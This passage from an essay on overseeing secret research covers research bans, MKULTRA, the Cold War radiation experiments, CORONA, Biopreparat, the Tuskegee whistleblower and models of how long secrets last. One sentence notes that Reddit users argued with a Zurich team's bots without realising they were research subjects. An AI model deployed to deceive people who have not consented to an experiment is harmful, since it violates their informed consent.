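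The cases support this argument only in part. The United States had not banned Cline's or Halford's research. Each could have sought permission for a trial at home, and Cline had applied for it. They seem to have left to avoid delay or the risk of refusal, so legalising embryo editing under strict conditions would not necessarily keep an impatient researcher in the country. Halford had also given injections in Illinois before he went to St Kitts.

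Defenders of bans reply that even a determined scientist needs funders, a clinic, trained staff and patients to run a trial, and that a ban gives all of them a reason to refuse. He Jiankui's case offers some evidence for this. A consultant sounded out investors for He's proposed medical tourism company but later withdrew, and He hid the nature of the work from some hospital staff, perhaps partly because he expected them to object.

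The evidence on funders is mixed. Rational Vaccines attracted $7 million from the billionaire Peter Thiel's investment firm and a related fund after the St Kitts trial, according to Caribbean News Service, so the lack of FDA oversight did not deter these investors. By April 2018, however, the company told CNN it was taking a more "classical" approach to developing its vaccine. A company that hopes to sell a medicine in the United States will eventually need FDA approval. An embryo-editing company could instead make its money from patients who travel to a foreign clinic, which would weaken the pressure to follow FDA rules.

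Some simple arithmetic helps to compare the two arguments. Suppose that without a ban ten groups would attempt a risky experiment, and that with a ban eight give up and two move abroad. The ban still reduces the total expected harm unless moving makes each remaining experiment more than five times as dangerous. In general, a ban reduces expected harm if

share of projects that continue × increase in danger per project < 1

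Nobody has measured either number for embryo editing or gain-of-function research. The known cases probably make displacement look more common than it is, because a ban's successes, like those of professional codes, are hard to see. But projects that stay hidden abroad aren't counted either.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits of the research that a ban prevents. The American Society for Microbiology objects to the July 2026 policy for this reason. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a prohibition on research to detect, prevent and treat illness.

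Bans seem to deter some research rather than merely move it elsewhere, because most scientists, clinics and investors have something to lose at home. But a ban that only withholds public money is more likely to just move the work. It leaves the private project lawful, so a clinic or an employee has no violation to report, and it gives the government no right to know that the project exists. A law that applied to everyone could prohibit the most dangerous experiments and require private laboratories to register the rest. Enforcing it would still depend on someone noticing an unregistered laboratory, as happened in Reedley because of a garden hose.

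## Can research that a state keeps secret be overseen?

A government can hide research more thoroughly than a private laboratory. It can make disclosure a crime and pay for the work from accounts that auditors are not allowed to inspect. It may also have good reasons for secrecy, because publishing details of a weapon or a spy satellite helps an enemy to copy or evade it. Overseers must therefore keep the work secret too, and they usually depend on the agency they oversee for information.

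### MKULTRA

In the early 1950s American officials became convinced that the Soviet Union and China had mastered mind control. In April 1953 Allen Dulles, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), authorised a research programme called MKULTRA and put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge. Joseph and Poznansky recount in *Secret Innovation* (2024) that Dulles set aside $300,000 free of financial controls and let the researchers experiment at will. The agency's bookkeepers had orders to pay on the signatures of Gottlieb and the head of his division, without asking what the money was for.

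Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people who had not agreed to take it. In San Francisco, sex workers lured people to a safe house where CIA staff secretly drugged and watched them. In 1953 Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, died in a fall from a New York hotel window about a week after the CIA gave him LSD without his knowledge. Dulles wrote to Gottlieb criticising his judgment, but the letter was not a formal reprimand and the experiments continued.

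The CIA's inspector general examined the MKULTRA programme in 1963. He warned in his report that many medical authorities considered such research unethical and that some of the activities might be illegal. He also noted that the staff kept no records of how they planned and approved tests. The CIA then stopped testing drugs on unwitting Americans, according to *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the record of a hearing by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

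The inspection therefore worked, but it came ten years after the programme began. An earlier inspector general was excluded from the regular reviews of MKULTRA and strongly opposed the project when he learned of it. Joseph and Poznansky quote a Senate finding that the project might have ended in 1957 if someone had told him about it then.

In January 1973 Gottlieb, who was about to retire, had the MKULTRA files destroyed with the authorisation of Richard Helms, then the CIA's director. Joseph and Poznansky write that Congress had already asked to see the files. But the hearing record dates the destruction to about two years before the Senate's investigations, so Gottlieb and Helms were more likely guarding against future questions than defying a request.

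Congress learned of the programme in 1975, when a presidential commission and two Senate inquiries looked into the CIA. The agency's deputy director told one of them that more than 30 universities and other institutions had been involved. The files were gone, so most of what the investigators knew came from the 1963 inspection report. Nobody they questioned could remember the details.

Two years later a CIA employee answering freedom-of-information requests found seven boxes of MKULTRA papers. A budget office had sent them to a records centre in 1970, contrary to normal practice, so the people destroying the files had missed them. The boxes covered 149 subprojects and raised the number of institutions known to be involved from about 30 to 86. Six subprojects had definitely tested drugs on unwitting people, and some of another 19 may have. Most of the papers were financial and revealed little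 about what the researchers had done.

The CIA found the boxes in March 1977 but did not tell Congress until July. Its new director, Admiral Stansfield Turner, said he was convinced that nobody had tried to hide them during the earlier inquiries. Gottlieb testified that September in closed session, with immunity from prosecution, according to HistoryNet's *Gottlieb Testifies On CIA Drug Program*.

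The CIA also deceived some of the researchers. It paid them through intermediaries that hid the source of the money, so a university could not have reviewed the work as CIA research. The protections for research subjects that followed the Tuskegee study covered work funded by the health department, and Senator Edward Kennedy proposed extending them to the CIA and the Defense Department. His bill passed the Senate unanimously in 1976 with the CIA's support.

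### The radiation experiments

During the Cold War, the US government also sponsored experiments that exposed people to radiation. In January 1994, President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate them. It reported in October 1995.

The experiments included injections of plutonium into hospital patients, which began under the Manhattan Project. When the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the project in January 1947, its officials decided to keep the injections secret. A chapter of the committee's report, ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, attributes this decision to worries about public relations and legal liability and finds no evident security reason. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes a 1947 AEC memo instructing staff to classify papers on human experiments that "might have adverse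 effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In the early 1970s, officials reportedly still gave bad publicity as a reason for withholding details of the injections.

From 1951, presidential orders allowed officials to classify information only for national security. Officials got around this informally by telling people at meetings on defence-related medical research that the information was unclassified but should be kept from the press and the public. The AEC also falsely denied sponsoring human experiments while one of its divisions was advertising their success, and researchers used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants.

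Even rules meant to protect people were not widely known. In 1947 the AEC set requirements for research on patients but seems to have told few of its researchers about them. The defence secretary's 1953 memorandum on human experiments was secret. Patients could hardly insist on rights they had never heard of, and their doctors may not have known about them either.

ACHRE did not estimate how much of the secrecy was meant to avoid embarrassment. The committee accepted that some secrecy was justified in many cases, and found that since about 1950 officials had very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people. For some programmes, though, it found clearer evidence of a public relations motive than of a security one. When it asked surviving participants in 1995 why they had kept the collection of human tissue secret, they struggled to reconstruct a security reason. Officials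 may have had other reasons that they never wrote down, but their written reasons are still evidence of their motives.

The full extent of the secrecy took decades to emerge. In late 1993, congressional auditors knew of 13 secret, deliberate releases of radiation by the government. Later searches found far more. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that full details of 250 releases near Pueblo lands in New Mexico had come out only in 1994, and that agencies had broken the rules of their own time. Because officials had often failed to keep adequate records, some people who lived downwind of nuclear tests still wondered whether they had been told everything.

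### What became of the committee's recommendations

ACHRE did not call for a ban on classified research on people. It wanted such research to be rare and recommended five conditions for it. Clinton responded in March 1997 with a memorandum to federal agencies, the White House's *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997), which adopted most of them in some form:

| Recommendation in 1995 | Memorandum of 1997 |
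|---|---|
| Obtain informed consent from everyone | No waivers of consent |
| Tell participants which agency is the sponsor | Required, with an exception for minimal-risk studies if the answer could compromise intelligence sources or methods |
| Tell participants that the project is classified | Required, with an explanation of what that means |
| Get approval from an independent panel of outside experts and citizens with security clearances | Approval from an ordinary review board that includes a cleared member from outside government |
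| Keep permanent records | Required |

The biggest change was to the fourth recommendation, where a panel of outsiders only became a board that might have just one. In return, the memorandum let any member who opposed a project appeal its approval to the agency head and then to the White House science adviser. It also required agency heads to approve each project personally and to report how many classified studies they had under way and how many people took part. The totals were to be published every year.

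The memorandum gave agencies one year to write these protections into the Common Rule. They do not seem to have done so. Instead, individual departments applied the protections through their own instructions. The Energy Department, the AEC's successor, issued a notice in January 2016. Aftergood (2016), in *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy*, reports that the department's lawyers had determined only the year before that Clinton's policy still applied to it.

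The Department of Energy's notice, *Protection of Human Subjects in Classified Research* (2016), is stricter than Clinton's memorandum about the outside board member, who may not be a federal employee or a contractor at one of the department's sites. It is looser about approval, because a designated official may approve a project after deciding whether to brief the energy secretary, whereas Clinton required the head of the agency to approve every project.

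The Defense Department has similar rules. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research*, a full board must review all classified studies, at least one voting member must come from outside the federal government, and dissenting members may appeal to the defence secretary. The department amended the underlying instruction in July 2025, according to Michigan State University's guidance.

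Congress did not make the memorandum's conditions permanent. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 1997 would have denied federal support to classified research that no review board had examined. The *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000* would also have required board approval. Neither became law, so a later president could withdraw the memorandum without congressional approval.

ACHRE also wanted the government to consider compensating people harmed in future federally funded research. *Building Public Trust*, the administration's response by the Human Radiation Interagency Working Group, declined to propose a new system because there was no finding that many people were being unfairly denied compensation. For past experiments, ACHRE recommended payment where people had suffered physical harm or where officials had deliberately hidden people's participation to avoid liability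 or embarrassment, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The second ground matters for secret research because such concealment would justify payment even without physical harm.

### Why managers may choose not to look

Dulles could have asked Gottlieb what he was doing. Joseph and Poznansky use game theory to explain why a rational manager might choose not to ask, even if asking took no effort and the answer were certain to be accurate.

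The model has a researcher and a manager. The researcher has an idea that might prove valuable or harmful, and a pilot study would help them find out which. Running the pilot carries a political risk, such as scandal or a charge of wasting public money, and deploying the finished product carries another. Whoever authorises a step bears its full risk, while the other person bears only a share, because the public partly forgives people who did not know or did not decide.

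In an open institution, the researcher can't run the pilot without the manager knowing. The manager would bear the full cost of the pilot and, if it succeeded, of deployment. If the idea looks unlikely to work, the manager refuses because the expected benefit is too small to justify these costs.

In a secretive institution, the researcher can run the pilot before going to the manager. She bears the pilot's full cost, but if the results are good, the manager will authorise deployment and bear most of the cost of that. This prospect makes the pilot worthwhile for her, even if she and the manager want the same things and are equally sensitive to scandal. Most theories of this kind instead assume that employees hide things from their bosses because their aims differ.

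Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an idea has a 0.2 chance of working. The pilot always passes a good idea and passes a bad one 10 percent of the time. The chance of a pass is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28. The chance that an idea works, given that it has passed, is

0.2 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.71

The pilot turns a long shot into a good bet. Now suppose that a working idea is worth 10 units, a failed one is worth nothing, deployment costs 4 and the pilot costs 1.5. Anyone who did not authorise a step bears a quarter of its cost. Deploying the idea untested would lose 2 units on average, so the manager will not do that. The other choices look like this:

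| Choice | Expected result for the person choosing |
|---|---|
| Manager authorises the pilot openly | 0.28 × (7.1 − 4) − 1.5 ≈ −0.6 |
| Researcher runs the pilot secretly | 0.28 × (7.1 − 1) − 1.5 ≈ 0.2 |
| Manager suspects a secret pilot and does not look | 0.28 × (7.1 − 4) − 0.4 ≈ 0.5 |
| Manager looks and stops the pilot | 0 |

The manager would refuse the pilot project if asked, but he benefits most if it goes ahead without his knowledge. If he looked into it, he would have to either approve it and take full responsibility, or stop it and lose the possible benefit. Joseph and Poznansky call this a "don't-ask-don't-tell" equilibrium. They suggest that Congress may similarly tolerate secrecy because it wants the inventions and fears that closer supervision would let them leak to foreign rivals.

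Because a researcher working in secret could easily fake the results, the manager also needs someone who cares little about the scandal the pilot might cause but a great deal about whether the product works. Joseph and Poznansky call such people "unscrupulous patriots" and think Gottlieb was one. After nearly a decade, he concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful in operations.

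The model's main weakness as a guide to policy is that harm to the people in an experiment counts only as far as it troubles the officials or might get them punished. In the example, the whole project has an expected benefit of 2 units before anything is subtracted. If the pilot did 3 units of harm to people who never found out who was responsible, it would do more harm than good, but neither official would have a reason to choose differently.

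The model also depends on the secret pilot being informative. Kennedy told the 1977 hearing that the CIA had admitted its drug tests made little scientific sense. The agents who watched the subjects were not qualified observers and seldom had access to them after the first few hours. An outside reviewer might have pointed out these flaws, but secrecy kept outside reviewers away. If a poor pilot passes half of all bad ideas, the chance that a passed idea works falls from 0.71 to 0.33, and deployment in the example is no longer worthwhile.

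MKULTRA fits the model only in part. Ignorance protected the managers, but they also tolerated some of what they knew. Gottlieb never explained why he kept details from his superiors, and Helms, whom the paper treats as a manager, knew about some of the LSD work and supported tests on unwitting subjects in 1963. The model predicts that managers who discover controversial details will shut down that part of the programme. But after Olson's death, Dulles learned that Gottlieb's team had drugged Olson without his knowledge, and tests on unwitting subjects continued for about another decade.

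### CORONA, the success

Joseph and Poznansky's other main case is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. In the mid-1950s the Air Force had a satellite project, WS-117L, that was classified but open inside the government. Congress received details, and the secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, ruled that nobody could build even a mock-up without his approval. No one had yet put a satellite into orbit, Quarles was under pressure to cut inessential spending, and President Eisenhower was promoting the peaceful use of space. Quarles refused to approve a serious development programme.

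The project's staff then devised a plan called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it was cancelling WS-117L and replacing it with a scientific satellite, while the real project restarted secretly under the CIA, whose director could spend money without providing receipts. Eisenhower insisted that only a handful of people know, and apparently approved the project in a note on the back of an envelope. In August 1960 the secret satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory.

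CORONA is a fair counterexample to the claim that secret research is always a cover for abuse. It produced valuable intelligence, and its political difficulties came mostly from fears of waste and of provoking the Soviet Union. But it is weaker evidence that the work had to be kept secret from managers. Officials took the technology far more seriously after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as effectively a separate case, so it's hard to know whether the Air Force would have changed its mind anyway. The president also knew about CORONA, so its staff had found a more willing manager rather than working without one.

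Two cases that the researchers chose themselves cannot show whether secrecy produces more good research than bad. Their theory predicts that secret institutions will discard a larger share of their ideas than open ones, but classified failures are hard to count. Still, CORONA's designers needed to hide a camera from an enemy, whereas MKULTRA's staff needed to hide the experiment from its subjects, which suggests that a cleared reviewer should first ask who the research is being hidden from.

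### Biopreparat and a treaty without inspectors

Internal oversight is of little use if the government itself wants to break the rules. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Between those dates, the Soviet Union, one of the three countries that held the treaty's official documents, set up a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It made medicines and vaccines, but it also hid a large programme to develop weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox.

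The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could raise it with the other government or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Weapons laboratories were also hard to tell from vaccine laboratories at a distance, because both grow dangerous organisms and the convention allows research for protective purposes.

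In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The laboratory belonged to the same weapons effort as Biopreparat but was not part of it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the site, and scientists disagreed for years about the cause.

The West learned the scale of Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. When British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991, their hosts evaded questions and insisted that the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

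Inspections might not have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The visitors in 1991 had Pasechnik's information and still met with denials, and a government can clean a laboratory before inspectors arrive. But a right to inspect would have forced Soviet officials to prepare for visits or refuse them, and either would have made the deception harder. Governments later negotiated a verification agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The convention did give other countries a standard by which to condemn the Soviet programme once they knew about it.

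### Overseeing secrets in secret

Countries usually oversee their own secret research by giving some overseers security clearances. Cleared review boards can examine a study before anyone is exposed to a risk, which inspectors and legislators rarely do. The Energy Department's board must also decide whether participants need to see classified information to give valid consent. But a cleared member who objects can't consult an uncleared expert or appeal to the public, and appeals go first to officials of the agency that wants to do or host the research.

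Outsiders can't easily judge how well these boards work. Aftergood notes that the Energy Department did not describe the classified studies its rules cover. According to a departmental memorandum he quotes, almost all of them are for other federal sponsors. In Pozen's terms, an annual count makes a deep secret shallower, because it lets outsiders know there are studies to ask about without revealing secrets about any particular one.

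Inspectors general work inside an agency and can demand documents. The 1963 inspection is the best evidence that they can stop abuse, but the earlier inspector general was not told about MKULTRA, which best shows the limits of the role. A 1989 law strengthened the CIA's inspector general by requiring Senate confirmation and reports to Congress. According to the Department of Energy, in the 1990s that office also reviewed the agency's past human experiments, and the National Archives began an independent review of the CIA's record-keeping. The record-keeping review was at least as important, because inspectors can examine little once the files are gone.

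Legislative committees are more independent, but before the 1970s they barely scrutinised the CIA. A former CIA historian quoted by Joseph and Poznansky described scrutiny of the intelligence budget as between "cursory and nonexistent". The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. These committees can hold closed hearings and refuse funding. But like governments that receive confidential reports from AI companies, they depend heavily on what the organisation they oversee tells them. The Senate committee's 2014 report on CIA interrogation found that the agency had not told even the committee's leaders about its harshest techniques until after using them, and had not told most members until 2006.

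Each of these overseers does better with a source of information that the project's staff do not control. The boxes of MKULTRA records survived because a budget office had filed its own copies. Spending records can reveal that a project exists, which is enough for an inspector or a committee to start asking questions, though they won't reveal whether an experiment is ethical. The CIA's special accounts make its spending harder to check. In 2001 a senior GAO official said that the GAO had no access to some of these accounts and had not actively audited the agency since the early 1960s.

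## How does hidden research come to light?

Old records can reveal research that everyone involved kept quiet about, as the MKULTRA boxes that a CIA employee found in 1977 did. This can take decades. Between 1946 and 1948, a team from the US Public Health Service deliberately infected people in Guatemala with syphilis and other sexually transmitted diseases. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* puts the number at around 1,500, including soldiers, prisoners and psychiatric patients. None gave informed consent, and the researchers never published the experiments. John Cutler, the physician in charge, later donated his papers to the University of Pittsburgh. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, the historian Susan Reverby found the Guatemala documents while reading those papers for her work on the Tuskegee syphilis study. The US government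 disclosed the experiments in 2010, 62 years after they ended.

Other secrets have lasted only months:

| Case | What exposed it | Time from start to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Halford's vaccine trial on St Kitts | His company's press release | 7 months |
| The uncertified plasmid at UCSF | Rumours among scientists, then a reporter | About half a year |
| He Jiankui's edited embryos | His registry entry, which a reporter found | 20 months |
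| The Tuskegee study | An insider who went to the press | 40 years |
| The Guatemala experiments | A historian reading donated papers | 64 years |

Secrets came out soonest when the researchers wanted credit. Halford's company and the UCSF team had publicised their results, and He Jiankui was about to. Scientists have to disclose a discovery to be recognised for it, while a government agency that only wants to use the results can keep them secret indefinitely. Five cases are weak evidence, and the table can't include research that is still secret, but the wish for credit is probably one of the main reasons that academic secrets come out.

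Accidents are a less dependable way for hidden research to come to light. A garden hose led to the discovery of the Reedley laboratory, but scientists argued for years about the cause of the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

Victims can complain only if they realise that someone has experimented on them. The people the CIA drugged in San Francisco did not realise it, and neither did the Reddit users who argued with the Zurich team's bots. Patients who know they are in a study are better placed to complain. The bioethicist Carl Elliott writes in *Tuskegee Truth Teller*, published in The American Scholar, that several research scandals in the University of Minnesota's psychiatry department stayed hidden for years until mistreated subjects or their relatives contacted reporters.

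Reporters are involved in most of these cases, usually because someone brought them information or left it where they could find it. They can also inform people who have no stake in the project, whom an internal complaint cannot reach.

### Peter Buxtun and the Tuskegee study

The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study hid its purpose from the men in it, whom they told only that they had "bad blood", but not from other doctors. *Tuskegee syphilis study whistleblower dies at age 86* (Stobbe, 2024) reports that about a dozen articles on the study had appeared in medical journals over 20 years. In 1965 a doctor in Detroit read one of the published reports and wrote to the Public Health Service to object. Officials did not respond, according to EBSCO's *Newspaper Breaks Story of Abuses in Tuskegee Syphilis Study*.

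Peter Buxtun joined the service that year. His job was to trace people in San Francisco who might have syphilis and persuade them to get tested, so that doctors could give penicillin to those who needed it. He overheard a colleague talking about a man in Alabama who had gone insane from the disease. A doctor had given the man penicillin without knowing that he was a research subject, and officials were upset. Buxtun telephoned the Communicable Disease Center, now the CDC, and asked what it had on the study. It sent him about ten reports.

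In November 1966 Buxtun wrote to William Brown, who ran the venereal disease section, and asked whether anyone had told the men what the study was. Brown drafted a reply describing them as volunteers who were free to leave, but apparently never sent it. He summoned Buxtun to Atlanta in March 1967. The officials there included John Cutler, who had led the Guatemala experiments and was also deeply involved in Tuskegee. By Buxtun's account, Cutler furiously lectured him that the work was serious and the men were willing volunteers. Buxtun then read aloud from one of Cutler's own reports, which said that the men would not have taken part without the offer of burial expenses. Cutler protested that a colleague must have written that.

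Buxtun wrote again in November 1968, warning that a study whose subjects were all Black was "political dynamite". The following year the agency convened a panel to review the study, but the study continued. The American Scholar describes the panel's members as experts from outside the Public Health Service, while according to a timeline from the Milbank Memorial Fund (2022), they were primarily CDC researchers. If the timeline is right, the agency was largely reviewing itself. Bill Jenkins, one of the first African American epidemiologists in the health department, also objected and set out his concerns in a newsletter he had helped to start, but this did not stop the study.

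By then Buxtun had left for law school, but he kept bringing up the study with journalists he knew. One declined to discuss it, saying he dealt with news all the time. Edith Lederer, a young Associated Press reporter, eventually asked to see the documents and sent them to her bureau chief. Her more experienced colleague Jean Heller wrote the story, which appeared on July 25, 1972, more than five and a half years after Buxtun's first letter. The study ended about four months later. The CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee* says this was on the advice of a panel the government convened after the news reports.

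The central facts Heller reported had already appeared in medical journals. Most of the doctors who saw the articles had accepted the study, and the officials who received Buxtun's complaints were responsible for it. But newspaper readers and members of Congress had no reason to defend it. An internal complaint is therefore a weak safeguard when it goes to the people who run the project, even if the complainant has the documents and persists.

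### How often do insiders report?

Buxtun's persistence was rare, but many scientists do report what they see. The best-known figures come from a Gallup survey for the federal Office of Research Integrity, which Titus, Wells and Rhoades discussed in a 2008 commentary in *Nature* (summarised in Fisher 2008, *Survey*). Gallup wrote to 4,298 scientists with NIH grants, each from a different department, and asked about the previous three academic years (Wells 2006, *Observing and Reporting Suspected Misconduct in Biomedical Research*).

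Of the 2,212 who gave usable answers, 192 (8.7 percent) said they had seen suspected fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in their own department. Two reviewers read their descriptions and discarded those that did not fit the federal definition, which left 164 scientists and 201 incidents. According to the respondents, someone had reported 58 percent of these incidents to the institution and nobody had reported 37 percent. They did not know or did not say whether the rest had been reported. The respondents had themselves reported 24 percent of the incidents.

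Some of He Jiankui's confidants said they did not know where to take their concerns. Among the scientists who knew whom to tell at their institution, 70 percent described an incident that someone had reported, compared with 32 percent of those who did not know. The second group had only 22 people, and scientists may have learned whom to tell by going through a report. Still, the difference is large and fits what the confidants said.

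The survey probably understates the problem of secret research. About half the scientists did not reply, and those who did could describe only what they had noticed. The reviewers also excluded nine incidents because they concerned human subjects or review boards, a category that would include hidden experiments on people.

Figures on workplace fraud suggest that tips matter more than formal checks. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) studied 2,402 cases from 143 countries for its 2026 report. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected, according to Accounting Today's *Organizations lose 5% to fraud each year*. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) also found that tips exposed 43 percent of cases. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips uncovered almost three times as many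 frauds as internal audits, the next most common method, and that 55 percent of the tips came from employees. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds (0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 0.24).

There is little reason to expect the same rate for secret research. A company losing money to a thief wants to know about it and may run a hotline to find out, while a laboratory or agency that hopes to benefit from a hidden project may prefer not to know. The ACFE's figures also cover only detected frauds.

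Insiders also have good reason to fear retaliation. Elliott cites a 2010 study in which scholars at the universities of Chicago and Toronto examined 216 corporate frauds. In more than 82 percent of the cases where a named employee had reported the fraud, that person was fired, quit under duress or was otherwise punished. People who report anonymously may do better. When Gallup asked scientists what would make colleagues more likely to report misconduct, the most common answer was protecting the identity of the person reporting.

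### How long can a group keep a secret?

A larger group contains more people who might talk. Grimes (2016) modeled this idea in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to test popular conspiracy theories such as the faked moon landing, which by his count would have required 411,000 NASA employees to stay silent.

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any given year, whether on purpose or by mistake. One leak is enough. The chance that at least one of them leaks in a year is

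φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks occur independently of one another. The chance that the secret is out by year t is then

L = 1 − exp(−t × φ)

In the case most favourable to the conspirators, he puts p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, at 4.09 in a million. If ten people keep a secret for ten years, the group's yearly chance of exposure, φ, is about 0.000041, and the chance over the whole period is about 0.04 percent. For 60 people over a year and a half, φ is about 0.000245, but the chance over the whole period is again about 0.04 percent. The results are close because, for small groups, the chance of exposure is roughly p times the number of person-years, which is 100 in the first case and 90 in the second.

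The second example roughly describes the circle around He Jiankui. On these figures, the odds were about 2,700 to 1 against his secret coming out when it did. In the model, a leak is a rare lapse by someone committed to the secret, so it leaves out the most likely source of exposure in this case, a leader who wanted everyone to know eventually. The model fits his confidants better, since none of them is known to have alerted an authority.

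Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time the secret came out, and calculated the smallest p that would make this true.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
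| The Tuskegee study, from 1947 | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The head counts are very rough. The 30,000 is the security agency's entire staff. The 6,700 is a modern count of Public Health Service officers, and most of their predecessors would have had nothing to do with syphilis. Grimes deliberately overcounted to favor the conspiracy theories, since a larger group makes each member look more discreet. If only 67 people had known about Tuskegee, his estimate of p would have been a hundred times higher.

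Tuskegee is an odd choice in any case, because it was not a secret project outside peer review, as *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* points out. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because all three secrets came out, and including some that never did would lower p. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks his generous head counts more than offset it.

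Applying his method to He Jiankui's case, with 60 people over a year and a half, gives a p of about 1 percent a year, some 2,500 times the favourable figure. Even with the FBI estimate, the secret would have had only about a 2 percent chance of coming out in that time. These estimates vary too widely for the model to predict how long a particular small group will keep quiet.

Critics found other problems within days. A writer for Little Atoms ran a simulation and discovered a calculus error in the part of the model that deals with conspirators dying or leaving. In some of Grimes's curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this. The error did not affect groups of constant size, so the two examples above still follow from the model. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called Grimes's input values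 "completely unsupportable", and the economist Richard Tol complained that Grimes had overlooked standard statistical work from 1972 on probabilities that change with time.

The formula also gives strange results for very large groups. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so even a million conspirators would have about a 37 percent chance of keeping their secret for a year. This doesn't matter in practice for a group of 10 or 60.

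Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* rejects the model's mathematics but accepts its basic idea, that a secret is more likely to come out as more people learn it and more time passes. Grimes thinks that conspiracies last mainly because few people know about them, rather than because those people are unusually discreet. A small research team is therefore less likely to expose itself, because it has fewer people who could leak. The number of insiders isn't the only factor, though, since ten people with a duty to report might have done more to expose He Jiankui's work than all 60 people in his circle.

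### The reporting channel that WHO was supposed to create

In December 2018, weeks after He Jiankui's announcement, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a committee on how to govern human genome editing. Its 18 members included Alta Charo, who had said it was unclear how anyone could have raised concerns about him. The committee's report, *Human Genome Editing* (2021), recommended a mechanism for confidentially reporting research that might be illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe. The mechanism would have a clear reporting system, a transparent investigation process, and support and protection for people who made reports. WHO would receive the reports, at least at first, and pass each one to whichever regulator, ministry, academy, journal or funder was best placed to act.

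WHO does not seem to have created the reporting mechanism. In July 2021 it promised to bring interested groups together to develop one, Science Africa reported. *Governing with public engagement* (2024) still discussed a WHO reporting body as an idea for the future. In May 2026, WHO's overview page *Human genome editing* listed the committee's outputs, including a governance framework and a registry of trials, but no reporting channel. A lack of money may be part of the explanation. The committee wrote that there was little desire for new mechanisms, partly because resources were short, and warned against giving WHO tasks without funding.

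According to WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry*, the registry collects its data from existing trial registries, so it can include only trials that researchers have chosen to register. The committee also warned that unscrupulous stem cell clinics had registered unproven procedures to make them look properly approved.

A reporting channel would have given Matthew Porteus somewhere to report He Jiankui's work in January 2018, two months before the embryo transfer that led to the twins. WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said that the organisation could respond to a report by demanding that the country's authorities take action, according to the Manila Bulletin's *WHO details steps to ensure human gene editing is safe, ethical* (2021). But TRT World's *WHO committee calls for global database of human gene editing research* notes that WHO cannot compel countries to cooperate, even in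 a public health emergency. If Chinese officials were supporting He Jiankui, as some accounts claim, they might have ignored the demand or warned him.

Pressure without legal force has worked before, though. Robin Lovell-Badge, who also sat on the WHO committee, cited scientists in Russia, Ukraine and Turkey who had planned controversial editing experiments and came under pressure not to proceed. In the Russian case, WHO's director-general called on regulators everywhere to refuse requests to do such work, and the Russian health ministry then said it would not approve the research. Outsiders could apply that pressure because the researcher had talked about the plan publicly. A confidential channel would be meant to give them the same chance when a researcher has said nothing in public.

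*Governing with public engagement* lists several drawbacks of the reporting channel. Scientists might use it to harass one another, and investigating every report properly would be cumbersome. Someone would have to protect the people who report and make a final decision about those they accuse. No mechanism exists for dealing with a country that permits irresponsible work. The paper still favours a modest version, in which an international body such as WHO receives anonymous "expressions of concern" and passes the serious ones to national bodies with the power to investigate. That seems worth trying, because it would cost far less than a global regulator and remove one of the most common excuses for silence. It would do little about other reasons for silence, such as loyalty to a former student or trust in an ethics approval that may have been forged.

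### Should journals publish unethical research?

Scientific journals can make secret research less rewarding by refusing to publish it. *Governing with public engagement* suggests that He Jiankui might never have attempted his experiment if he had known early on that journals would reject it. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required investigators to enter a clinical trial in a public registry before its journals will consider the results. He Jiankui wanted to publish in a journal, and this rule may be one reason he posted the registry entry that exposed him.

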